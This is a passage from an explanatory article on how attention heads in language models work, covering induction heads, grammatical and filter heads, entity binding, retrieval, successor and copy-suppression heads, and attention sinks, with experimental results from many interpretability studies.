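1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back, to "urs". It writes a mark into the residual stream at "leys" that amounts to "urs came before me".
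2. At the second "urs", the query of the induction head has a large dot product with keys that contain this mark, so the head attends to "leys".
3. The head's OV circuit copies "leys", which raises its score as the next token.

This is K-composition, because the early head's output feeds into the induction head's keys. The induction head matches the mark, and the identity of "leys" affects only what it copies.

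A single layer cannot normally do this. In the first layer, the key at "leys" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains no information about "urs". A head at the second "urs" could find the first "urs", but it could copy only "urs" from there. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites theoretical work in which a single layer can do it if its vectors are exponentially larger.

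Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, in proportions adjusted during training. The key at "leys" could then contain "urs" without relying on an earlier head. One-layer models with this change showed the improvement in prediction that had previously required two layers, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

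Other circuits can produce the same behavior. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit that works through the query. An early head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one. A high prefix-matching score therefore identifies a head's behavior but not the circuit that produces it.

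### An abrupt change early in training

In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. To see how this affected predictions, they compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Before the change, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token. Afterward it was about 0.4 nats lower, and the difference stayed there for the rest of training. This means that the model went from giving the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 to giving it about 1.5 times as much, on a geometric average.

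The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little of the later advantage.

In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, predictions improved mostly where the text repeated itself, such as at "leys", but some got worse. The first "Mrs Potter" comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley", and the model now predicted "Dursley" again. We would expect such errors from a head that copies what followed a token's previous occurrence.

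### Learning from the output backward

It is puzzling that gradient descent finds these two heads, because they are useful only in combination. The later head relies on information written by the previous-token head, and that information doesn't help with induction until the later head can read it.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied how these heads form using artificial sequences of characters. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare. A few "trigger" characters were always followed by the same character within a sequence, but that character changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look it up earlier in the sequence. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, a two-layer model predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

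The data also determined how general the induction head was. When all sequences used the same trigger characters, the head was active only for those characters. When the triggers varied, it was active for every repeated character, and accuracy was 95%.

To follow the learning process, Bietti and colleagues froze most of a simplified model and trained only three attention matrices. They found that learning ran backward from the output:

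1. **The output matrix of the second layer.** Attention is nearly uniform at first, so the head passes on an average of the whole sequence. The correct successor is always somewhere in that average, while other characters may be missing. The matrix therefore learns to raise the scores of characters that the sequence contains.
2. **The keys of the second layer.** Now that copying works, attending to the correct character reduces the loss. Its position already holds a faint trace of the trigger, because the first layer has averaged over all earlier positions. The keys learn to match this trace.
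3. **The keys of the first layer.** The trace becomes stronger if the first layer attends only to the previous position, so a previous-token head develops.

Untrained attention resolves the puzzle by supplying a weak version of each missing part. The model has to learn the output side first, as the score gradient would suggest. When Bietti and colleagues held the output matrix fixed, training the keys did not help.

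They proved that one gradient step on each matrix, in this order, is enough to build the mechanism. The proof assumes unlimited data and fixed random embeddings that are nearly perpendicular to each other. It shows that the gradients point toward this mechanism, but real training updates all the weights at once and takes far more than three steps.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, point out that Bietti and colleagues' model can miss patterns late in a sequence, because it learns a separate link for each pair of neighbouring positions and the links for late positions are weak. They prove that with relative positions, the model instead learns a single link to "one position back" that works equally well throughout the sequence.

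### Nineteen directions, three of which matter

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, described the course of training more fully. Their model reads $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLPs. Each layer concatenates its output to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps different kinds of information separate.

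If items and labels are vectors of $D$ numbers, this model has $28D^2$ parameters, or 280,000 for $D = 100$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training explores only 19 directions in this space, whatever the size of the model. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- All parameters start at zero.
- Each step uses the average gradient over all possible data.
- Rotating all the items, labels or position vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged.

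The last assumption simplifies the problem most. If no direction in the data is special, the average gradient cannot favour one, so it can only scale whole blocks of a matrix up or down. Three scaling factors describe the first layer, twelve the second and four the output.

During training, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When only these three were trained, the model learned in nearly the same way but slightly faster. This part of the result comes from experiments, not from the proof.

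Muşat and colleagues then proved how long the head takes to emerge. They also assumed that only the three numbers can change, that training is continuous, that all inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and that the question always concerns the last pair. The output number emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. The second-layer number follows, and then the first-layer number, both after times proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the head take about four times as much training to emerge.

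The square arises because the early signal for where to attend is the product of two small factors. With uniform attention, the correct label makes up about $1/N$ of what the second layer passes on, and the first layer leaves a trace of the correct item at that label with a strength of about $1/N$.

Once the output and second layer are in place, the first layer gets a strong gradient and learns quickly. This may explain why the change looks abrupt, since the slow progress before it barely affects the loss. The order is the same as in Bietti and colleagues' experiments, although the task and architecture differ.

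Neither account explains which heads in a large model become induction heads. The random starting values seem to play a part. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three ordinary training runs with different seeds produced induction heads at 12 different places, none shared between runs. When three runs started from the inner layers of a model already trained on English, three of the four heads that formed were the same in every run.

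### What the training text contributes

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to individual training samples in four openly available Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used gradients to estimate how much giving each sample slightly more weight would change a head's score.

The training samples that most influenced the formation of induction heads were highly repetitive: XML and LaTeX markup, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Removing the top samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. The samples that influenced one induction head also influenced the others.

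Yet the head does not depend on a small set of special texts. When Chen, Luo and Pan randomly masked the gradients of 95% of the samples during the period of rapid growth, the score still rose noticeably. A random 5% of a batch gives a noisier estimate of the same average gradient, and ordinary text is full of repetition. The most influential samples were also spread evenly through training, and those from other periods worked as substitutes. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the signal accumulates steadily until the head appears. However, the masking began after more than a thousand steps of normal training, so it does not show that 5% of the data would have been enough from the start.

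More repetition in the training text does not produce every kind of copying. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the same or reverse order. The forward copies strengthened induction heads, but the reversed copies produced hardly any heads that copy backward.

The causal mask may be part of the reason. To continue a reversed sequence, a head must find the token that came *before* the earlier occurrence of the current one. The mask prevents that token from attending to its successor, so its key cannot contain information about which token came next. This rules out the simple method of matching the current token against that information in the keys, though a method that uses information added to the query would still be possible.

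### Predicting when the head appears

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). A simple formula fits the number of updates $U$ after which induction heads begin to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context size. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates with a batch size of 16 and about 780 with a batch size of 512. Because larger batches contain more text, those updates process about 46 million and 407 million tokens, respectively. A figure in tokens, such as Olsson and colleagues' 2.5 to 5 billion, therefore depends on training settings such as batch size.

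Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and runs with other random seeds gave similar results.

According to this formula, longer contexts reduce the number of updates, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' model they increase training time. In ordinary text, a longer context brings more tokens per update and more repetitions to learn from. In Muşat and colleagues' task, it adds only distracting pairs, since each sequence still has just one question. Aoyama and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for a similar conflict with an earlier study of recall tasks.

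Aoyama and colleagues also asked how much repetition a text needs for these heads to form. They described repetition by its frequency, the share of tokens that have appeared earlier in the text, and its reliability, the chance that such a token is followed by the same token as before. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed whenever reliability was 0.3 or higher, but at a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, even when frequency was 0.9. Data with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains exactly as many repeated pairs as data with those values swapped, but only the first produced induction heads. With the values swapped, a head that copied the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten.

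### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

In-context learning means using earlier text in the prompt to predict later text better, without changing the model's parameters. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models. Much of the later disagreement arises because researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Others use few-shot accuracy, where they give the model a few examples followed by an incomplete one, such as "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Japan:", and count how often it continues correctly.

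For the loss measure, the evidence is good in small models. When Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the late-token advantage disappeared. They did not ablate heads in their large models and described the evidence there as mainly correlational. However, they found that some induction heads in a large model also matched words across languages or followed abstract patterns, which makes a wider role plausible.

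In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found a different cause of few-shot accuracy. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To identify function-vector heads, they inserted each head's average output on a task into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

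Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap, but many heads score fairly high on both measures, so ablating induction heads also removes some of the model's ability to represent tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, performance in models above 1 billion parameters fell little more than when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. On the loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size.

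An ablation can show that a finished model relies on a head, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head impaired copying in some small models but had only a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. A weak effect may mean that other heads do the same job. Ablating a finished model also cannot show whether an ability needed induction heads to develop.

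To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, researchers have to change training. Chen, Luo and Pan found that the loss measure of in-context learning improved when adding data strengthened induction heads, and worsened when deleting data hindered them. This is stronger evidence than seeing the two increase together during training, but repetitive data may also teach a model other things, and they acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible.

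Sabry and Belz's snippets made induction heads more active without consistently improving few-shot results. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple function tasks. Ablating its strongest induction heads also hurt its performance more than it hurt that of the models trained with snippets, so the extra copying practice had apparently produced unnecessary heads.

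Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, took the opposite approach and removed the reward for copying. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the text. The model still reads these tokens, about 32% of the total, but gets no gradient from predicting them. They compared a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way with one trained normally:

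| Measure | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

HAPAX greatly weakened copying but left few-shot accuracy almost unchanged on the 34 tasks, which require the model to produce answers from its own knowledge, such as capitals or translations. Accuracy improved when copying an answer from the examples could not help. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying, so HAPAX weakened copying through its choice of tokens rather than their number.

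Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss measure using only positions where copying cannot give the answer, and the sudden improvement in the normal model disappeared. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues found therefore seems to be mostly the arrival of copying, and other kinds of in-context learning develop without it.

Induction heads might still help those other kinds develop. Yin and Steinhardt saw some heads begin as induction heads and later become function-vector heads, but never the reverse, and they speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the more complex one develop. Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX, which is evidence that they don't strictly need induction heads. But HAPAX left one strong induction head and several weaker ones, so a small amount of prefix matching may still be necessary.

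## What do trained heads select and relate in text?

An induction head relates a token to whatever followed its earlier occurrence, regardless of what either token means. Other heads respond to distance, grammar or meaning. Early studies found them by comparing attention weights with relations that linguists had marked in a text. Later studies mostly changed something inside the model and measured the effect on its output. In *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models*, a review of 191 studies, Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues (2026) call the later approach functional and credit it with uncovering what attention causes.

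### Neighbouring tokens and parts of words

The simplest relation is distance. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) measured it in BERT, an early Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can attend forward as well as back. On average, four of its 144 heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave that much to the next token. Seven of these nine heads were in the first six of the twelve layers.

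In heads that attend to a neighbouring token, the query and key match mainly on position, and the head moves information about that token. In models with a causal mask, the neighbouring token can only be the previous one, and heads that attend to it supply the first step of induction.

A previous-token head also links the parts of a split word, such as the two tokens of "Dursleys", but it would link adjacent tokens from different words in the same way. Before studying grammar, Clark and colleagues had to recombine the split words, which made up about 8% of the words in their data. They summed the attention to a word's parts and averaged the attention from them.

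### Grammar without labels

In "The company sold the factory", "factory" is the direct object of "sold". Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT's eighth layer in which direct objects attend to their verbs. They tested it on newspaper sentences with grammatical relations already marked, and 86.8% of direct objects gave the most attention to their verb. In many grammatical relations, the two words are usually the same distance apart, so they also compared each head with the best rule that always chooses the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, the best rule chooses the word two places to the left, which is the verb in 40.0% of cases.

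| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article to noun | "the" to "factory" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | "factory" to "sold" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition to its object | "in" to "Leeds" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "car" to "factory" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to verb | "company" to "sold" | 58.5 | 45.5 |

A head that is right 70.4% of the time does only as well as always choosing the next word, so a head's accuracy needs to be compared with a simple baseline.

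Another head, in layer 5, linked words that refer to the same thing. In "The mayor resigned after she lost the vote", the head should attend from "she" to "mayor". It identified a correct antecedent for 64% of pronouns, compared with 29% for choosing the nearest other mention and 70% for a simple system of hand-written rules.

BERT trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English by predicting hidden words and judging whether one passage followed another. It was given no grammatical labels during this training; Clark and colleagues used them only to score the finished model. In phrases like "the mayor's office", one head linked "'s" to "office", whereas the annotators' convention is to link "mayor". Presumably these patterns arose because they helped the model predict hidden words.

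Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the analysis on larger models. They also tested a model with the same design but random parameters, because the best of 384 heads for a relation might score well by chance. The best head in the trained model linked 86.4% of objects to their verbs, compared with 12.9% in the random model. Always choosing the word at a fixed distance gave 40.5%. The best head in RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer, reached 69.3%.

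No single head handled grammar as a whole. Htut and colleagues used each head's attention weights to build complete sentence trees, but these were little better than trees that link each word to the next. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention of all 144 heads together with word embeddings. It found the word that governs a given word 77% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports a similar classifier that distinguished related from unrelated word pairs with 85.8% accuracy and named the relation with 71.9% accuracy. However, a trained classifier can pick up information that the model never uses.

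Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar heads in models that translate from English. In an English-Russian model, the best head for attending from verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always picking the word at a fixed distance from the verb. The best head for attending from verbs to their subjects was right 45% of the time in a model trained on a standard translation dataset, and 77% in one trained on film subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest that this relation matters more for translating subtitles, where 53% of subjects are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in the other dataset. They also found a first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in a sentence.

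Removing 38 of the 48 attention heads in the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale. Heads that tracked position or grammar were among the last removed. Removal gives better evidence of a head's importance than attention weights alone, but that part of the model kept training as heads were removed, so the remaining heads could take over some of their functions.

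*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still presents both findings as accepted, that heads specialise in linguistic relations and that many heads are dispensable. Its explanation is that splitting a layer's total key size across several heads reduces interference between relations, until each head becomes too small. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Htut and colleagues examined what information the grammatical heads move or tested what happens when they are removed. The 86.8% result therefore shows that a head tracks direct objects, but not that BERT relies on that head to do so.

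### Membership of a category

Suppose a prompt lists "truck, peach, hammer, scarf" and then asks for the fruit. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads in Meta's Llama-70B that attend from the end of such a prompt to "peach". They call these filter heads, after the programming function that selects list items meeting a condition.

To find out what the head's query contains, the researchers saved it from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted it into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. The query therefore carries the condition "is a fruit" in a form that works on other lists.

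Replacing one head's query often failed to change the model's answer, because other heads still carried the original condition. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to select a small set of heads whose queries would change the answer when replaced together. The mask selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. With their queries replaced, the model chose the fruit in 86% of trials.

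The query might have contained the answer from the first list instead of a condition. To rule this out, the researchers took queries from prompts whose lists contained no fruit, and the replacement still worked in 80% of trials. Adding the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" made the model choose an item that met either condition in 65% of trials.

The keys encode the meaning of the items. After inserting the fruit query, Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the key of the fruit with that of an unrelated item, such as "peach" with "hammer". The model then answered with the unrelated item in 432 of 552 trials. This is unusually complete evidence for a claim about attention, because it tests both the query and the key and measures their effect on the answer.

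The 79 heads were found using prompts about types of object, but they also worked for some other conditions. Replacing their queries succeeded in 84% of trials for people's professions, 58% for the country of a landmark and 50% for people's nationalities. It succeeded in only 4% for rhyming words, so these heads select by meaning rather than sound.

Sen Sharma and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the model needs filter heads for some tasks. On prompts it had answered correctly, removing the 79 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, whereas removing 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. The model depended much less on filter heads to count the matching items or check whether there were any. After the researchers removed the heads they had found for those tasks, accuracy was still 90% for counting and 99% for checking.

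Everything so far applies to prompts that put the question after the list. When the question came first, replacing the queries had almost no effect. The causal mask prevents the list items from attending to a question that comes later, so the model has to compare the items with the condition at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it processes it and store the result at that item's position.

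Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the vectors of the listed items with vectors from other prompts, chosen so that only one item was marked as having matched a question. The model chose that item, even though it answered neither of the questions in the experiment. The same replacement had little effect when the question came last. The model thus has two ways to do the same task, and the order of the prompt affects which one it mainly uses.

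Lee, Belinkov and colleagues have since located the directions that represent categories in the queries and keys of two smaller models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, 2026).

### Binding an attribute to its entity

To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to keep track of who loves what. Word meanings don't help, because nothing about the name "Ann" suggests pie. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, then finds the answer by matching labels. Other researchers reported that the model uses the pair's place in the list, going from "pie" to "second pair" to "Ann".

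Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that place in the list is reliable only for short lists. They describe three mechanisms that work together:

- The positional mechanism looks for a pair at a certain place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer token itself, which the model has worked out at an earlier step.

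The causal mask makes the third useful, even though it seems roundabout. "Ann" comes before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain the information that Ann loves pie, and a search for "pie" cannot find a match there. But the vector at "pie" can contain information about Ann, so the model can first get a pointer to "Ann" and then follow it.

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts like these:

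| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second text, saved the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original text. The inserted vector could mean "second pair", "Ann's pair" or "the token *pie*". In the original text, these meanings lead to the answers "jam", "ale" and "pie" respectively, so the model's answer shows which meaning the model used.

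When the text contained 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were entities from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made the choice more precise for these middle groups. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered more when the answer came last, as the causal mask would suggest.

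Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds up the three mechanisms and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula scored 0.95 on average for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for treating all candidates as equally likely. A version that used only a blurred position scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the improvement came from allowing for imprecise positions, and the rest came from the other two mechanisms.

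The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also held when filler sentences separated the groups, although the lexical mechanism weakened as the filler grew. At 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

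These experiments replaced the whole residual stream at one position, so they show what information guides the retrieval but not which heads perform it. Lee and colleagues partly address this by locating binding features in the queries and keys.

### Retrieving a fact from a long text

A common test of long-context models hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They looked for heads that copied the answer from the text, and gave each head a score:

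$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{answer tokens that the head copied}}{\text{all answer tokens}}$$

A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token and the model produces that token next. When the model writes "sandwich", for example, the head must attend most to "sandwich" in the hidden sentence. The head's query has to match the next token of the answer, and the head moves that token's identity to the output.

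In each model, about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1 across roughly 600 tests. In one version of Llama 2, twelve heads were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". When Wu and colleagues disabled the strongest heads, the model began to leave out parts of the answer. As they disabled more, it made up fluent but false answers. Disabling 50 retrieval heads brought every model's test score below 50 and did much more damage than disabling 50 random heads.

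Disabling the same heads cut the score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%. It also hurt step-by-step reasoning, because the model had to refer back to the problem, but made little difference when the model answered directly from its own knowledge.

The score counts only literal copying, so it misses heads that help find the right passage without copying from it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses essentially the same method to detect the heads through which it aims to improve long-context models.

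### Succession

A model should complete "If this is January, the next is" with "February". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads whose OV circuit maps an item in a series to the next one. If such a head attends to "Monday", it raises the score of "Tuesday", and it does the same for numbers, months and letters. To qualify, a head must rank the correct successor above every other member of the series for more than half of the tokens tested. The test measures only the effect of attending to a token, not which tokens the head attends to.

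Researchers looked for features that the different series share in one Pythia model and found ten, one for each final digit. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head produce "eighth", as if it had received "seventh". Edits that raised the digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, but they failed for days and letters, so shared digits are only part of the explanation.

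In ordinary text, succession accounted for 38% of this head's improvement to prediction. The head also helped complete acronyms, so it has several functions.

### Suppressing a repeated word

Some heads make the model less likely to repeat a word. In GPT-2 Small, early layers tend to complete "All's fair in love and" with "love", because the word has just occurred. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes how a head near the end of the model corrects this. At "and", the head's query matches the word the model is about to predict, so the head attends back to "love". Its OV circuit then lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

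They checked both halves using the model's parameters. On the QK side, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query for a predicted word scored highest with that word's own key. On the OV side, for 84.7% of words, the word the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head did except this mechanism, and 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained. They measured this on ordinary web text, not only on chosen examples, which makes their analysis one of the most thorough accounts of a single head. The mechanism also explains why earlier researchers had found "negative" heads that seemed to work against the correct answer. In their tasks, the correct answer was a name from the prompt, which name-mover heads copied to the output and the negative heads suppressed.

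In this case, a high attention weight on "love" makes the model less likely to output "love". We cannot tell from attention weights alone whether a head promotes or suppresses the word it attends to.

### Ranking heads by what they write

The studies above start with a behavior and look for heads that produce it. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) starts with a concept, such as countries or colours, and ranks every head by how much of its output the concept explains. The method uses the model's final matrix, which has a vector for each token in the vocabulary. For countries, it takes the vectors for a list of country names and measures how well a combination of a few of them reproduces a head's output over many prompts.

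In Mistral-7B, this approach identified heads associated with nationalities, months, numbers and politics. To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the top heads' output, so that each head subtracted what it had previously added to the residual stream. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect.

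The method also worked for a less clearly defined concept. Reversing 32 heads associated with offensive words reduced the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. In a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads associated with colours changed the description of a small dachshund's clothing from "a pink sweater" to "a sweater". Multiplying the output of such heads by five added colour words.

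Reversing a head makes it work against the concept, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. The results therefore show that a few heads can steer the model's output, but not that the model depends on them. The ranking also doesn't use attention, so it identifies heads that write country names but not where that information comes from.

### How far the types recur, and at what depth

The same types of head appear in many models, but in different places. Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in all four model families they examined. The heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and versions trained further from it, so later training mostly kept the same heads. The correlation was below 0.1 between families. Wu and colleagues attribute this low correlation to different training recipes, but chance may be enough to explain it, since induction heads also form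 in different places when only the random seed changes.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in three model families, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The evidence for copy suppression is more detailed, but most of it comes from a single head in one small model.

A head's depth depends partly on what it needs from earlier layers. Heads that match on position need very little, and in BERT most of them are in the first half of the model. Filter heads are concentrated in the middle of Llama-70B's 80 layers, by which point earlier layers could have written each item's meaning into its vector. The copy-suppression head is in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small, since it can act only once the model has a prediction to suppress. The order is only approximate, since two of BERT's four previous-token heads are in layers 7 and 8, around the same depth as the head that links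 objects to verbs.

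## Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

In the most common attention pattern in large language models, a head gives most of its attention to the first token, whatever the prompt is about. The first token is usually a start token, a marker that precedes every text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call a position that receives attention in this way an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, and found that they made up 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

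Clark and colleagues had already seen something similar in BERT in 2019. The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues, who in 2023 were trying to run models on endless text by storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Keeping four of them fixed the problem. Since these tokens carry almost no information about the text, the model must have needed them for something else.

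### How a head can do almost nothing

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If all its scores are equal, it outputs the average of the values, which is rarely zero. A sink has a high score and a value close to zero, so a head that attends mostly to it outputs something close to zero.

We can see this in the earlier example, "Aunt Sally smiled", where the head's weighted average at "smiled" was (7.6, 3.3). Suppose we add a start token at the beginning, with a score of 7 and a value of (0.1, 0.1), and change nothing else.

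| Position | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 7 | 1096.63 | 0.990 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Aunt | 2 | 7.39 | 0.007 | (10, 0) |
| Sally | 1 | 2.72 | 0.002 | (0, 10) |
| smiled | 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | (10, 10) |

The average is now (0.17, 0.13), a vector about 38 times shorter than before. But the head can still produce a large output for another query. If that query had a score of 12 with "Aunt", the weight on "Aunt" would be 0.993 and the average would be about (9.9, 0).

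For a sink with score $s_0$ and a value of exactly zero, the effect is

$$z_i = \frac{S}{e^{s_0} + S}\, \bar{z}_i$$

where $S$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the other positions and $\bar{z}_i$ is the average without the sink. The sink's score therefore works as a threshold, and the head contributes little unless another score comes close to it.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

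### A proof that some tasks need a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved a version of this idea in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. In the task, a model reads a start token followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger mark. The model must output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

To solve this task almost perfectly, a one-layer softmax model must give nearly all its attention to the start token, which has no content, at every position except the trigger. Its output at those positions must be close to zero. If it gave noticeable attention to tokens with content there, its OV circuit would have to erase that content. But the same OV circuit has to pass the content on at the trigger, so it cannot also erase it.

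The result depends on the softmax. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights add up to one. This model solves the task exactly, and no position except the trigger attends to the start token. He trained small models with each kind of attention, and they behaved as the theory predicts.

For deeper models, the proof shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. In a trained four-layer model, one head gave the start token almost no attention while others had strong sinks. The proof also leaves out MLPs and the residual stream, and it assumes a task that requires an output of zero. It explains why heads like the one in Gemma need a sink, but not why 78% of heads in a very large model have one.

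### Protection against over-mixing

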